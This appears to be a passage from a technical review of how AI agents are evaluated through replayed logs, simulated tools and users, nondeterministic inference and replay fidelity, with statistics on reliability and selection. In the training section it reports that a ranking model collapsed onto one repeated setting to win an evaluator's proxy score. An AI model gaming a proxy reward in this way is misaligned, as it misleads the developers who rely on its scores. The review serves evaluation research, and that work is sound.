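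ToolBench tests agents on a large collection of public APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data from online services. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests some months after ToolBench's release and got lower pass rates than the published ones for all four methods they tried. Only 44.4% of the API calls still succeeded. When they disabled some of the working tools, pass rates fell substantially, so missing services probably explain at least part of the earlier decline.

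### Tools played by a language model

Guo and colleagues replaced the APIs with a server that tries three sources in turn. It first looks for an exact match among about 165,000 saved calls. If there is none, it calls the real API. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a reply from the API's documentation and up to five saved calls to the same API. Every call gets a reply, so a sequence of calls that was not recorded can still succeed.

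A label from such a run depends on which source supplied the reply. Suppose an agent looks up order 4418, and neither the file nor the shop can supply a reply. A language model simulating the tool, given its documentation, can produce a reply in the right format and may correctly reject a request that lacks an order number. But it has no record of what the customer bought or paid. If it replies that order 4418 was a 60-dollar chair, the agent may refund 60 dollars and pass, though no such order exists. Simulation is more reliable for replies that follow from a tool's rules than for replies that report facts.

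The server also saves each simulated reply to the file of recordings. This makes later tests consistent, since every model that asks about order 4418 gets the same chair. But any details invented for the first model to make a call are then given to all the others. *GroupTravelBench* also has a language model write replies to unmatched calls, using the eight most similar recordings as examples. But it keeps these replies in a separate file, and researchers can later repeat the unmatched calls on the real services.

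*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025), the successor to Guo and colleagues' benchmark, replaces the general-purpose simulator with a model trained to imitate more than 7,000 real APIs. One version received further training on about 110,000 real calls collected for the earlier benchmark. Such training can teach a model how an API formats its replies and which errors it returns, but not today's price or a particular customer's order, which must come from another source.

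### A ledger that exists only in text

Test designers can supply those facts by writing them down before the test. Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) do this in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* for customer-service agents at the payment company PayPal. Each of their 208 scenarios lists what the user wants, what the user knows, what the company's database contains, and how the database should look at the end. For the lamp, the database facts would include order 4417 and its price, and the expected final state would be a completed refund of 40 dollars.

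But there is no actual database. When the agent requests the refund, a language model simulating the payment tool returns success or failure based on the facts. Another model, the state tracker, generates a description of what the database would now contain from the whole conversation, and the next simulated tool call uses that description. At the end, a judge model compares the final description with the expected state. Chuang and colleagues chose this design to save work, since AppWorld, a benchmark with a fully programmed environment, needed about 100,000 lines of code.

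The label now depends on the tool simulator, the user simulator, the state tracker and the judge, all of which are language models. Chuang and colleagues measured the effect of changing these models. Their default setup uses one OpenAI model for all four roles. A second setup uses GPT-5 for the simulators and the tracker, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the judge. A third uses Gemini for all four. The table shows the share of goals each agent completed.

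| Agent | Default | GPT-5 simulators, Gemini judge | Gemini in every role |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 85.8% | 75.8% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, fine-tuned | 77.3% | 71.9% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% | 65.8% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.7% | 62.2% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.6% | 53.8% | 64.6% |

All three setups rank the agents in the same order, which is good evidence that the ranking does not come from one model's quirks. The scores are less stable. With Gemini as the judge both times, changing only the simulators and the tracker moved the agents' scores by 5 to 11 points. The fine-tuned Qwen model's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro ranged from 1 to 9 points. A company could use such a test to choose between agents whose scores are far apart, but could not treat a score of 76% as the share of real customers who would get what they wanted.

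Chuang and colleagues also compared the models' work with human judgements. In 82.7% of 50 conversations, two experts and the judge all agreed on whether the agent had reached the goal. In a separate check of 50 intermediate states, the tracker was right 92% of the time. It works from the full conversation at every step instead of updating its last description, so an error in one state need not carry over to the next. But if a simulated tool has already given the agent a wrong balance, that reply stays in the conversation. These checks compare the simulation with its own written facts, not with how PayPal's real systems would have responded.

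### Customers played by a language model

A recorded customer can't answer a new question, so developers often have a language model play the customer too, and sometimes still call this replay. In *DQA*, Kapoor, Dundua and colleagues (2026) describe a "replay-based" test of IT support agents at Amazon. The test starts from 150 real support cases, but a language model plays the employee who needs help. Fixed rules determine the outcome of each repair, such as the problem persisting after a restart. Two agents that ask different questions get different conversations. The fault and its solution come from the real case, but the simulator determines the employee's patience, vocabulary and willingness to volunteer information.

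Two groups of researchers compared simulated customers with people on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline or shop requests and a program checks the final database. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with a simulator. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

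The simulators were easier to serve than people. They tended to give all the details at once, while a person might write only that they needed help with a return. Of GPT-4o's turns, 49% were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's turns. Zhou and colleagues combined such measures with success rates and satisfaction ratings in an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

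For a reward label, however, tone matters only if it changes the outcome. Zhou and colleagues also sorted the tasks by difficulty and calculated the average gap in success rates between simulated and human customers. The gap was 9.6 points with GPT-4o as the customer and 17.2 points with GPT-5.1, compared with 8.1 points between different groups of people. By this measure, GPT-4o predicted success almost as well as another group of people, even though it wrote very differently from people. The overall index ranks GPT-5.1 above GPT-4o, so a developer who chose a simulator by that index could get less accurate labels.

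In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the model that simulates the user can move an agent's score by almost nine percentage points. GPT-4o's success rate on 115 shop tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

Seshadri and colleagues then chose 18 tasks, three for each possible success rate in five simulated runs, from 0% to 100%. Participants in the United States had an average success rate of 45.2%, against 50% in the simulated runs, but the difference is small because larger errors in opposite directions cancel out. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where every simulated run had failed, and 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%. The gap at 0% is partly a result of how they chose the tasks. An agent that can solve a task 20% of the time still fails five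 times in a row with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so some tasks at the 0% level were probably easier than they looked. This explains less of the gap at 60%.

The simulator also represented some customers better than others. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between human and simulated success rates, again by difficulty, was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A shop whose customers' style differs from the simulator's usual style may therefore get a less accurate label.

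Both studies show that testing an agent with simulated customers can give the wrong success rate. They don't show that it also ranks agents wrongly, because each study compared simulators with people mainly on a single agent. An equal ten-point error for every agent would leave the ranking unchanged. But if one agent handles vague requests much better than another, a simulated customer who volunteers every detail will hide that difference.

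### Worlds that carry on regardless

A simulator is necessary when the agent's actions affect what happens next, as they do when it deals with customers. In other tasks, the agent's actions don't affect the events it looks up. For example, reading about a storm doesn't change its path, and searching for news about a company doesn't change what journalists have already published.

Such worlds avoid the problem of missing routes. Let sₜ be the state of the world at time t, such as all news published so far. If the agent can't affect sₜ, each observation is a reading of a known state, oₜ = f(sₜ, aₜ), where aₜ is the agent's query and f is the search program. An evaluator who has saved the whole stream can compute the answer to any query, including those nobody made at the time. The support condition is therefore unnecessary, and for that period the replay gives the reward the agent would have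 earned live.

*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds tests of this kind from several weeks of news, market prices, company filings and Reddit posts. A simulated clock moves forward only when the agent chooses to wait, and searches return only what was available at the simulated time. In one of the eight tasks, the agent watches prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and must raise an alert before a price moves. In another, it forecasts which Reddit posts will become popular.

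These tasks keep the agent's influence small by scoring its alerts and forecasts. If the agent instead placed large bets on the prediction market, its orders would move the price, so the recorded prices would no longer be correct. Recorded popularity would also be incorrect if many people read the agent's recommendations and voted for the posts.

The recorded times must also be accurate. If the record dates an article two hours too early, an agent can raise an alert before the news existed. Jin and colleagues estimate publication times from both the publisher's date and the time a crawler saved the page. Their clock also stops while the model is thinking. This matters little for a task that lasts several weeks, but it would make a slow model look better than it is in a task where a delay of seconds affects the result.

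A more serious danger is that the model's training data covers the events being replayed. If the data includes reports that a company collapsed in May, the model can predict the collapse in a replay of April without finding any evidence in the news. The score then measures memory and overstates how well the model would do in a live run, where the future is unknown. Jin and colleagues use only data from after 1 March 2026, which is later than the known training cutoffs of the models they tested. Later models may have been trained on reports from those weeks, so Jin and colleagues published the software for building new worlds from more recent data.

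An agent's behaviour can still vary between runs when the world it acts in is replayed. Among the five strongest models on each task, scores varied more between repeated runs of the same model and setup than between models. In the Reddit task, one Qwen3.7-plus run checked for posts every 12 hours and scored 5.5 out of 100, while runs of the same model that checked every six hours scored 38. A few weeks of data are also only one sample of history, so an agent that did well in a calm spring may do badly in a market crash, however accurate the replay is.

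### Five months of stock trading

A live test avoids the leakage problem because the outcomes don't exist when the agent decides. In *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing*, Feng, Lau and colleagues (2026) ran a group of trading agents called Steward for 102 trading days, from April to September 2026. Steward read real news and prices but traded in a paper account, which records imaginary trades at real market quotes. It started with $100,000 and could put at most 20% of its money into one position. Orders of that size would hardly move the price of large US stocks, so the paper account can reasonably ignore their effect. The results could not show how a fund with billions of dollars would have done.

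Feng and colleagues then replayed the saved decisions. They took the portfolio that Steward's agents had decided to hold each day, applied the system's rules for selling, and calculated the return from recorded closing prices. The replayed portfolio gained 12.2%, but the account itself gained only 5.0%. Both results used real market prices, and the difference came from what happened after the agents made their decisions. Of the 492 orders, 180 expired or were cancelled unfilled, safety rules reduced some purchases, and price swings during the day triggered sales that the replay did not capture because it used closing prices. On average, the account had 56% of its money invested, compared with 79% in the replay.

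Market prices can be independent of the agent's actions even though its own account depends on them. A sound replay therefore has to recompute the agent's cash, holdings and unfilled orders after every action, and use the recording only for the market. Even the paper-trading account only simulates whether an order finds a buyer or seller.

For older data, Feng and colleagues avoided leakage by removing the language models, which could have remembered events such as the 2020 crash. They tested Steward's fixed safety rules on prices from 2015 to 2026, with stocks chosen at random. The rules reduced the largest loss from a peak under all 50 random strategies, lowering the median from 37% to 28%. The test therefore measured the effect of the rules but not the agents' judgement.

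Feng and colleagues also replayed 20 recorded mornings to compare Steward with a single model that received the same raw data. The single model's choices trailed the market by 1.35 percentage points over the next five days, with a standard error of 0.44, while Steward's showed no clear difference from the market. But each replayed morning began with the holdings that Steward had built up, not those that the single model's own earlier trades would have produced. They conclude that replays of 14 to 20 inputs can reveal differences in behaviour but cannot rank versions of the system by return.

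## Repeatable results and reliable agents

A replay is *repeatable* if it gives the same result each time and *faithful* if it reproduces the original run. An agent is *reliable* if it keeps succeeding in live runs. Replays are easy to repeat, but an unchanging score shows only that the replay is repeatable. For example, when the lamp refund is replayed two months later, the request falls outside the thirty-day limit every time, although the original run paid the refund. Even a faithful replay of the 40-dollar refund could come from an agent that gets such cases right only one time in three.

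### Twenty replays of one success

Suppose a developer replays the recorded refund twenty times and gets twenty passes. If these were independent live runs, the exact 95% confidence interval for the agent's success rate would be 0.83 to 1. When all n runs pass, the lower end is the success rate p at which that would happen only 2.5% of the time (pⁿ = 0.025).

But the agent acted only once. Once the first pass was recorded, the other nineteen were certain, so n is 1 and the interval is 0.025 to 1. The recording rules out little more than an agent that almost always fails.

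The same mistake makes large tests look more precise than they are. Suppose a developer has recordings of 50 tasks, replays each one twenty times and finds that 80% of the 1,000 scores are passes. The standard error is 5.7 percentage points, because there are still only 50 observations. Treating the 1,000 scores as independent would wrongly give 1.3 points.

### Succeeding on every attempt

A shop that handles the same kind of complaint every day needs an agent that gets it right every time. *All-attempts success*, usually written passᵏ, counts a task as solved only if all k attempts succeed. Khatchadourian contrasts it with pass@k, which requires only one success in k attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

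passᵏ = pᵏ and pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For p = 0.9 and k = 8, all-attempts success is 43%, while at least one success is almost certain.

To estimate passᵏ, an evaluator runs the agent n times on a task, with n at least k, and calculates the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If eight of ten runs succeed and k = 3, 56 of the 120 possible groups contain only successes, so the estimate is 47%.

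One recording cannot provide such an estimate. Any scoring rule assigns a number a to a recorded success and b to a recorded failure, so its expected value is a · p + b · (1 − p). This is linear in p, but pᵏ is not when k is above 1, so no choice of a and b makes the expected value equal pᵏ for every agent. Replaying the success eight times and reporting a passᵏ of 100% amounts to choosing a = 1.

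Recording more tasks doesn't show how consistently an agent solves each one if every task is recorded only once. Suppose one agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half, while another solves every task half the time. Both will succeed in about half of their recordings. But if each agent attempts every task eight times, the first will succeed on all eight attempts for 50% of tasks, and the second for about 0.4%.

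Twenty successes in twenty live runs still leave much uncertainty about repeated use. The 95% confidence interval for p, the chance that one run succeeds, starts at 0.83, so the interval for p⁸, the chance that eight independent runs all succeed, starts at 0.23.

Replaying only the tools is less restrictive. Kamiński and colleagues used recorded tools and required a pass on all three attempts, and their score does reflect variation in the model's behaviour.

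### Why models vary at temperature zero

If a model always chose the same token in the same situation, one live run would be enough to show what it does on that exact input. Temperature 0 is supposed to make token choices repeatable, but Gonuguntla's control branches often diverged at that setting too.

The variation starts with rounding. A model calculates a score for each possible next token from very long sums, and the computer rounds after every addition, so the order of addition can change the result. If the computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

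Such differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs whose texts diverge from one word onward. The first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it produced "have".

According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the order usually changes because the number of requests in a batch changes. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects how it divides up the sums. A user who sends the same prompt twice may therefore get different answers because other people were using the server. Another common explanation is that a graphics processor (GPU) works on many parts of a sum at once and adds them up in whatever order they finish. The paper says this is usually wrong for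 language models, because the routines that generate text normally fix the order, and the same calculation on the same batch gives identical results.

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

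Different hardware adds more variation. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three small models on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Depending on the model and benchmark, the models' text differed between at least two GPU types on 31% to 100% of problems. On a single GPU type, changing which requests shared a batch altered up to 25% of the texts.

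Their measurements also explain why the rates are so high. At about 1% of positions, the most likely token was at most about 10% more likely than the second most likely, and switching GPU types typically changed that ratio by about 6%. Each token has a small chance of flipping, but a run contains many tokens. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 per token, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of at least one flip. More precise arithmetic makes flips proportionally rarer, but Cooper and colleagues found no level of rounding error below which flips stop.

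(They also nearly mistook a changed prompt for a hardware effect. One model's template inserts the current date, and tests that ran past midnight showed divergence of up to 37.6% between GPUs that would otherwise have agreed.)

How much this affects a score depends on the number of problems in the test. Yuan and colleagues ran models in twelve setups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, about the same as the share of heads in 30 fair coin tosses would have. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation was only 1 point.

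Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found a similar pattern when they changed only how busy the server was. Across three levels of load, Qwen3-30B-A3B changed its text on 790 of 1,319 school mathematics problems and its final answer on 33. Its accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. However, each problem was a single question, and in an agent's run a changed word can alter later steps.

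### What deterministic serving fixes

Deterministic serving makes the server add numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. With this change, all 1,000 texts that Thinking Machines Lab generated were identical. In a separate speed test, answering 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Deterministic inference has seen limited use because it is slow. *LLM-42* reports that a single request that needs determinism can force the whole batch onto slower routines, which cut throughput by 56% in one test. In Xin and colleagues' tests, the deterministic modes of two widely used serving programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard modes. Their own system, which keeps the fast routines but fixes the rules for choosing between them, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. A developer who runs an open model can therefore now get repeatable output with little slowdown.

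The guarantee holds only for one model on one installation with the same settings. A different GPU or software version can change the text. Cooper and colleagues removed most of the hardware effect by fixing the order of addition in the model's linear layers, which do most of the calculation. For one model, the result still differed on one of 1,319 problems, because a part of the model they had not changed behaved differently on one GPU type. *Vosti* (2026) adds that fixing the arithmetic isn't enough if the server's scheduler or its store of earlier results can change what goes into the calculation. A company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't control the hardware or software that runs it.

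Deterministic serving also does not make a model more reliable. In Xin and colleagues' test, one deterministic mode produced the same text at every load level and answered 93.6% of the problems correctly, so it failed the same 84 problems each time.

Determinism can make reliability harder to measure. If the server and the tools are both deterministic, eight attempts at the lamp complaint produce the same run eight times, so passᵏ is either 0% or 100%. That figure is correct for that exact message on that machine, but another customer will word the complaint differently, and the agent may then take different steps. To measure reliability, the shop has to vary the customers' messages or let the model sample its tokens at random.

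A run that involves random choices can still be repeatable. Xin and colleagues generated 512 answers at temperature 1, recorded the random seed for each, and later reproduced all of them exactly while other requests were in the batch. An evaluator can use eight different seeds to get eight separate observations, and keep the seeds to repeat any run that needs investigation.

### Reproducing 71 failed runs

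Even when a model is repeatable, its environment can contain randomness. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tested how well replay reproduces old runs in AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as a phone, a music service and a payment service. They replayed all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147 runs by a GPT-4o agent. Each replay executed the archived code in a fresh copy of AppWorld, without using a model.

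Liu and Lu used two procedures. One applied each run's declared settings, including the seed of the random-number generator. The other also reset the generator to that seed before every interaction. They ran each procedure twice on each of the 71 runs, for a total of 284 attempts. A run counted as reproduced by a procedure only if both attempts matched the archive in everything the code printed, all changes to the databases, and the verdict, including the number of tests passed and failed.

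| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset each time |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

The two attempts always led to the same decision on whether a run counted as reproduced. A developer who checked only that replays agreed with each other would have missed that 29 of the 71 replays with declared settings failed to match the original.

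Most of the mismatches came from logins. AppWorld uses random numbers to set the expiry time of each login token (a string that proves the user has logged in), and 25 of the 29 rejected runs printed a different expiry time. All 41 runs with at most one login matched under both procedures. Of the 30 runs with more than one login, one matched under the declared settings and 27 matched with resets.

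When Liu and Lu ignored the printed text and compared only the databases and verdicts, the procedures differed in 4 runs instead of 26. In those four, the phone app's database differed, including its password-reset codes, but the verdict was the same. One further run took too long to finish under either procedure, so its final state is unknown.

The last row of the table offers only limited reassurance about reward labels, because all 71 runs were failures, and a run that has already gone wrong will usually still fail if a reset code changes. Liu and Lu did not replay the 76 successes, where a small difference could have turned a pass into a failure. They also kept the agent's code fixed, whereas a live agent that reads a different expiry time might do something else.

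Exporting the databases after grading would also have reduced Liu and Lu's number of reproduced runs, from 42 to 35 and from 68 to 58. AppWorld's grader redirects the export routine to another copy of the data, so the comparison would have rejected runs whose original databases matched. Exporting from the original copy corrected all ten affected cases under the reset procedure.

### The same rows, a different next step

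In one reproduced run of 65 interactions, including 20 logins, such checks missed a difference in the states of the random-number generators. Under both procedures, the run matched the archive on printed output, database changes and verdict, and the two final databases had identical rows.

Liu and Lu then added one call to each copy, asking the music service to send a password-reset code to the same email address. Both calls succeeded and returned the same response, but the databases then differed because each copy had generated a different code. When Liu and Lu set both generators to the same state before the call, the difference disappeared. They got these results in both repetitions.

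Two different reset codes can be equally valid, so this test doesn't show that the agent's chance of success changed. A second test on the same run had a more serious result. The 20 logins had produced 20 different tokens under the declared settings, but the same token every time with resets. Liu and Lu added code that logged out with the current token and then used the first token to read and extend a playlist. This worked when the tokens were different, but when they were identical, logging out cancelled the first token and the service refused both requests.

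A developer who branches from a restored prefix could therefore get a different reward depending on hidden state that passed every check. Liu and Lu chose this case because it was informative, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. They found no discrepancies in a smaller check of twelve runs from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, another test of tool use, but about three-quarters of the calls in those runs were simple file operations.

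### The same decision by another route

Whether live runs of an agent count as repeatable also depends on what has to match. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) gave two models 100 invented financial cases, half of them suspicious transactions and half data errors. The models ran live three times on each case, using tools that always returned the same result for the same request. Agreement is the share of runs that gave the most common result, so with three runs it cannot fall below 33%.

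| What had to agree | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tools called, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

Even when all three decisions agreed, the full sequence of calls differed in about two-thirds of cases. In one case, Claude used the same four tools in the same order and passed the problem to a person in all three runs. But in one run it searched the history with a different phrase and found nothing, while in the other two it found a record of 50 similar cases.

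Some of these differences don't matter, but the strictest comparison counts even a reworded explanation as a different path. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes comparing only the properties that later steps depend on. In the lamp example, these might be the order number, the amount and whether the agent checked the policy. An agent that read the policy before looking up the order would then count as having done the same thing as one that looked up the order first.

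Agreement can also be high when the records are faulty. In a separate test with 48 runs of two small models, Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from every record, then deleted all the calls. Agreement stayed at 100% both times because the same information was missing from each run of a case. Only a comparison with a separate log, kept by the program that ran the tools, revealed all the deletions.

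### Repeatable and wrong

The published evidence on whether more repeatable agents are also more accurate has changed between versions of one paper. The first version of Khatchadourian's *Replayable Financial Agents* used partly reconstructed data and reported a correlation of 0.45 between repeatability and faithfulness to the evidence. The second version used 4,705 measured runs and found a correlation of −0.11 between repeatable decisions and accuracy across 21 combinations of model and task. The 95% interval was −0.49 to 0.31, which is compatible with a moderate relation in either direction.

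The current version, a correction from September 2026, keeps the −0.11 only as a historical result. Khatchadourian has since excluded the investment portfolio task, one of the three, because its data were inconsistent, and has withdrawn the advice on which models to deploy. The tables for the other two tasks list twelve combinations. Their correlation is −0.21, with an interval of about −0.70 to 0.41, so they don't settle the question either.

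Still, a model can be repeatable without being accurate. On the 50 suspicious transactions, Qwen 2.5 7B made the same decision in every run of every case, but its decisions matched the answer key only 38% of the time. It chose "investigate" in 76% of cases, although the key gave that answer for just ten of the 50. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same decision in every run for only 72% of cases, but it was 68.7% accurate.

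These figures need some caution because nobody has independently checked the answer key, a software fault may have recorded some unreadable answers as a default decision, and the requests to Claude left out the intended temperature of 0. Taken at face value, they show that Opus was less repeatable than Qwen but was right on every attempt in more cases. Qwen was right every time in 38% of cases. Opus must have been right every time in at least 41%, since its accuracy was 68.7% and its runs disagreed in only 28% of cases.

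## Training and choosing systems on replay labels

Developers also use replay labels to train systems and to choose between them, so errors in the labels affect which system they end up with. A component trained on a log learns behaviour that scores well on that log, even if the same behaviour would fail live. Choosing among many candidates has a similar effect, because errors that happen to favour a candidate help it get the best replay score.

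### The best of twenty prompts

Suppose the shop writes 20 versions of its refund agent's prompt and scores them all by replay. Their live success rates average 70%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and replay adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 4 points to each. The replay scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning prompt will score about 79.3% on replay. On average, 3²/5², or 36%, of its lead over the mean comes from a higher live success rate, so it will succeed in about 73.4% of live runs. Replay therefore overstates the winner's success rate by about 6 points, even though its errors average zero across the 20 prompts.

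Choosing a prompt by its replay score is still better than picking one at random, which would succeed 70% of the time. But with 200 prompts instead of 20, the best replay score would rise to about 83.7%, while the winner's live success would rise only to 74.9%. Testing more prompts therefore improves the winner slightly but makes its replay score much less accurate.

Whether a second replay reveals the mistake depends on its cause. If the winning prompt scored well by chance on the tasks in the log, its score will drop on fresh recordings. But if the replay returns an error for every unrecorded call, and the winning prompt happens to avoid unusual calls, it will have the same advantage on new recordings made the same way.

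### Training on replayed requests

Training is a much wider search than choosing between systems, because every update moves the model towards a higher score. In *MetaStrategy*, Lai, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write settings for the program that orders items on the homepage of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. They ran logged requests through the current ranking software, and a separate evaluator model compared each resulting list with those of about ten existing ranking programs. No shopper saw these lists, and Lai and colleagues call the evaluator's score a proxy.

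One group of settings has 625 possible combinations. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a 4-billion-parameter model chose the same combination in 76.8% of its valid outputs, whoever the shopper was. Lai and colleagues then added the settings the model chose most often to the pool of competitors, so it could no longer win by repeating them. The share fell to 41.2%, and the evaluator picked the model's list for 11.3% of requests, up from 7.9%. However, the model's average score fell from 1.58% to 0.56% above that of a basic ranking rule, so the evaluator's scores don't clearly show which model is better.

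A smaller model, trained with help from two of the larger ones, was then tested live for seven days with millions of shoppers in each group. Clicks rose by 2.1% and the value of purchases by 2.8%, while the number of purchases did not change significantly. This is good evidence for the final system, but it doesn't show how the repetitive model would have done, because that model never served shoppers. The replay also underestimated how often the small model's list would win. The evaluator picked it for 16.2% of replayed requests and 27.9% of live ones.

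A model can still learn something from replay labels that it cannot learn from another model's opinions. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) trained two copies of a judge for the strategy game Freeciv on the same 3,592 pairs, one with replay outcomes as labels and the other with GPT-5.6 Sol's opinions. Both were then tested on 600 new "trap" pairs, a type on which Sol's opinions had agreed with the replay only 49% of the time. The copy trained on replay outcomes scored 61.0%, and the copy trained on Sol's opinions scored 39.1%. The test probably used replay outcomes as the correct answers too. If so, it shows that a judge can learn to predict replay labels, but not that the judge helps an agent win live games.

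Training on recorded answers can also fail to help. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FAER*, compared three rules for picking 32 of 256 recorded solutions to school mathematics problems, then fine-tuned a small model on each selection. The tuned models averaged 76.8% to 79.6% on new problems, compared with 80.1% before fine-tuning, and none of the differences was statistically clear. They cannot tell whether the recordings, the selection rules or the training settings caused this, because they did not run the planned comparison with the dataset's own reference solutions.

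The paper's clearest result came from regrading recorded answers to 512 problems. A better program for extracting the final number from each answer raised measured accuracy from 77.3% to 85.7%, although the answers were the same.

### An accurate critic that made agents worse

A critic is a model that watches an agent's run and predicts whether it will fail. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic on 7,636 recorded steps from two benchmarks. HotPotQA has questions that require combining several facts, and GAIA is a set of general assistant tasks. They labelled each step with the final outcome of its run.

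The critic's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.94 on recorded steps from new tasks. This is the probability that the critic rates a random step from a failed run as riskier than a random step from a successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Vasudev and colleagues then let the critic interrupt live runs whenever it estimated the risk of failure at above 60%, up to three times per run. In one version, called rollback, the program undid the agent's last action and let it try again. In the other, the action went ahead but the agent was warned that it might be about to fail. They tested each version with the critic's raw probabilities and with probabilities adjusted for overconfidence, making four variants. They used the critic's two training benchmarks and the household game ALFWorld, which had contributed no runs to the critic's training.

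| Benchmark | Agent | Success alone | Success with the critic, across four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7% to 54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7% to 70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7% to 38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9% to 14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% to 31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2% to 16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9% to 8.6% |
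| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4% to 15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3% to 16.6% |

With rollback and raw probabilities, MiniMax lost 26 points on HotPotQA and GLM lost none. The number of interruptions doesn't explain the difference, since raw probabilities triggered about 2.8 per task for MiniMax and 2.5 for GLM. The critic was somewhat less accurate on MiniMax's runs (AUROC 0.90) than on GLM's (0.97). But it was most accurate on Qwen's (0.98), and Qwen still lost between 2 and 7 points on HotPotQA.

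The labels explain how an accurate critic can do harm. They come from runs that nobody interrupted, so they show which runs fail if left alone. The log contains no warnings or rollbacks, so the support condition fails for the very actions that the critic triggers. (A router trained on a complete table of recorded answers avoids this problem.)

All the runs that the critic spoiled had been on course to succeed within their first two steps. Without the critic, Qwen immediately answered "Gweilo" when asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, but after three interruptions it gave Chinese characters instead of the romanised word. With the critic, the share of MiniMax's HotPotQA runs without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

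Much of the damage came from the interruptions themselves, regardless of how well the critic timed them. On HotPotQA, Qwen solved 51% of the questions with the critic and 49% when a program interrupted it equally often at random. With a simple rule that allowed interruptions only after the fifth step, it solved 53%, which was still worse than Qwen alone.

### Recoveries against disruptions

Whether interrupting helps depends on how many failures it repairs and how many successes it spoils. Let s be the agent's success rate alone. The *recovery rate* ρ is the share of its failures that the intervention turns into successes, and the *disruption rate* δ is the share of its successes that the intervention turns into failures. The agent fails a share 1 − s of all tasks, so the intervention rescues (1 − s)ρ of them. It spoils sδ. The net change in the success rate is therefore

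(1 − s)ρ − sδ.

Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time, and an intervention rescues 30% of its failures but spoils 15% of its successes. The intervention gains 20% × 30% = 6 percentage points and loses 80% × 15% = 12 percentage points, so the success rate falls by 6 points. It falls even though the intervention is twice as likely to rescue a failing run as to spoil a successful one, because successes are four times as common as failures.

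Rearranging the formula shows that the intervention helps only if the agent's failure rate, 1 − s, is above δ/(ρ + δ). In the example, this threshold is one in three. The same intervention would add 7.5 points for an agent that succeeds half the time.

A better critic would interrupt fewer successful runs and so reduce δ. Vasudev and colleagues estimated the most this could gain by counting rollback's effect only on HotPotQA questions that the agent had failed without the critic. The gain was 4.0 to 7.7 points, depending on the agent. Running the agent twice and always picking the better result would have gained 6.7 to 11.0 points, though this also assumes a perfect judge.

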